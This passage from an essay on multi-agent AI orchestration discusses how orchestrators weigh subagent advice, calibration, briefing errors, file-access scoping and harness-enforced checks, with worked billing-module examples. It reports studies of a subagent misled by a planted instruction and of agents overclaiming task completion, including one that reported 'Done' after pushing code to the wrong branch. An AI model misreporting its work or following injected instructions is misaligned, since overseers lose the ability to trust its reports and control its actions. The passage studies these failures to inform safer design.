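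A track record could supply the missing numbers, but models don't always use one. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five past rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong. After training with these records, one model answered 86.5% of coding questions correctly when it could read both peers' reasoning. It still scored 89.2% when the researchers swapped the peers' roles in the final round, so it was evidently judging the arguments and ignoring the record. Judging the arguments works only if one of them is sound. When both peers were wrong, the model's score fell to 32.4%, about half that of a version trained without peers.

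Zhou and colleagues had untrained models assess the peers from the record alone before seeing the new answers. When the peers gave answers without reasoning, separating the two judgements in this way raised the same model's score on the coding questions from 50.0% to 75.7%.

An orchestrator may know which subagent to trust and still not use that knowledge well. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), models in repeated negotiations accurately estimated one another's trustworthiness, but without guidance on using those estimates they did not get significantly better outcomes. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1% even when they knew which member was the expert, because they compromised. In the billing example, if one subagent has read the module and reports 0.30 while three others guess 0.50, averaging gives 0.45. But compromise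 also limits the damage one bad member can do, so an orchestrator that learns to defer to experts may become easier to mislead.

### Judging their own part

An orchestrator also has to estimate its own error, v, because delegating the decision beats acting alone only when b² + s² is less than v. Models tend to be overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), this gap on one set of command-line tasks was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

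An overconfident orchestrator can underestimate v and keep too many decisions, while one that believes its overconfident subagents' own estimates can underestimate s² and hand over too many. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by asking agents to look for bugs. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found that prompting alone did not make small open models reliable at choosing between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. Reinforcement learning improved those choices without reducing the models' ability to solve problems.

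Orchestrators can also introduce errors when they brief subagents. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a user who asked when the 2026 book *The Night We Met* came out. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. Trusting the subagent less would not have caught this mistake, because it was in GPT-5's question.

Orchestrators also don't limit access very precisely. In *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), twelve models created subagents and chose which files each could open. With every model, the subagents opened on average less than half of the files they were allowed to open. Some extra access is reasonable, since an orchestrator can't always predict which files will matter, but it gives a misdirected subagent more to damage or leak.

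### Advice that nobody weighs

An orchestrator that adopts whatever its subagents recommend has given them real authority, so asking for their advice is no safer than letting them act.

Suppose one of four subagents has been misled by a planted instruction to rewrite the whole billing module, and the other three each have a bias of 0.12. The orchestrator's loss is 0.333 if it follows the misled subagent and 0.0144 if it follows any of the others. If it follows a subagent chosen at random, its average loss is 0.094, which is worse than the 0.083 from guessing without consulting anyone. To do better than guessing, it must follow the misled subagent less than about 22% of the time.

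In TrustFork, the risky subagent governed execution in 20% to 22% of tasks, depending on the harness. Choosing at random among the four subagents would give 25%, so the orchestrators' judgement doesn't seem to have often kept the risky subagent from governing execution. The comparison is loose, because more than one subagent could act in a run and not every action did harm.

### Can software do the weighing?

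If orchestrating models weigh advice badly, the harness around them might do it instead. TrustFork tested this by blocking every change to the workspace until a subagent had gathered fresh evidence. With Minimax-M3 in OpenCode, the score for missed risks fell from 24.9 to 13.4 out of 100, but final harm hardly changed and the average task took 341 seconds instead of 153. In OpenClaw, another harness, the score for missed risks rose from 25.7 to 32.0. By default, a safer response reached the orchestrator in only 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks, compared with 65.6% in OpenCode, so a compulsory check often had little safer advice to draw on.

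Better software may also help stronger models most. *The Harness Effect* (2026), a vendor's paper, reports that stronger models gained more from the same harness, and that delegation to subagents was reliable only with the two strongest of the six models.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that a separate program, rather than the language model, weigh the agents' answers. The program would keep an estimate of each agent's reliability, update it with each result, and consult another agent only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost. They acknowledge that such a program can go wrong when agents share errors. Suppose three subagents, each right 80% of the time, all answer yes to a question where yes and no were initially equally likely. Their answer is 98.5% likely to be right if their errors are independent, but only 80% likely if they are copies that always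 err together.

Fixed rules can settle some questions without any estimate of reliability. In Li, Ma and colleagues' *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), a program turns a task's written requirements into checks, and the agent can't declare the task finished until the mandatory checks pass. Such checks are needed because the seven models tested in the paper claimed to have finished 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than they passed the official tests. Even real evidence of progress may not show that the task is finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done", but had sent the code to the wrong branch of the project.

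Li and colleagues' program leaves ambiguous and subjective requirements as advice to the agent. In the billing example, it could enforce "the tax tests must pass" but probably not "rewrite no more than necessary", which is the requirement that a biased subagent breaks.

A cap partly solves that problem, even when the orchestrator judges its subagents badly. A cap of 0.80 roughly halves the loss from following the misled subagent, so the orchestrator can follow that subagent up to about 44% of the time, instead of 22%, before guessing would be better.
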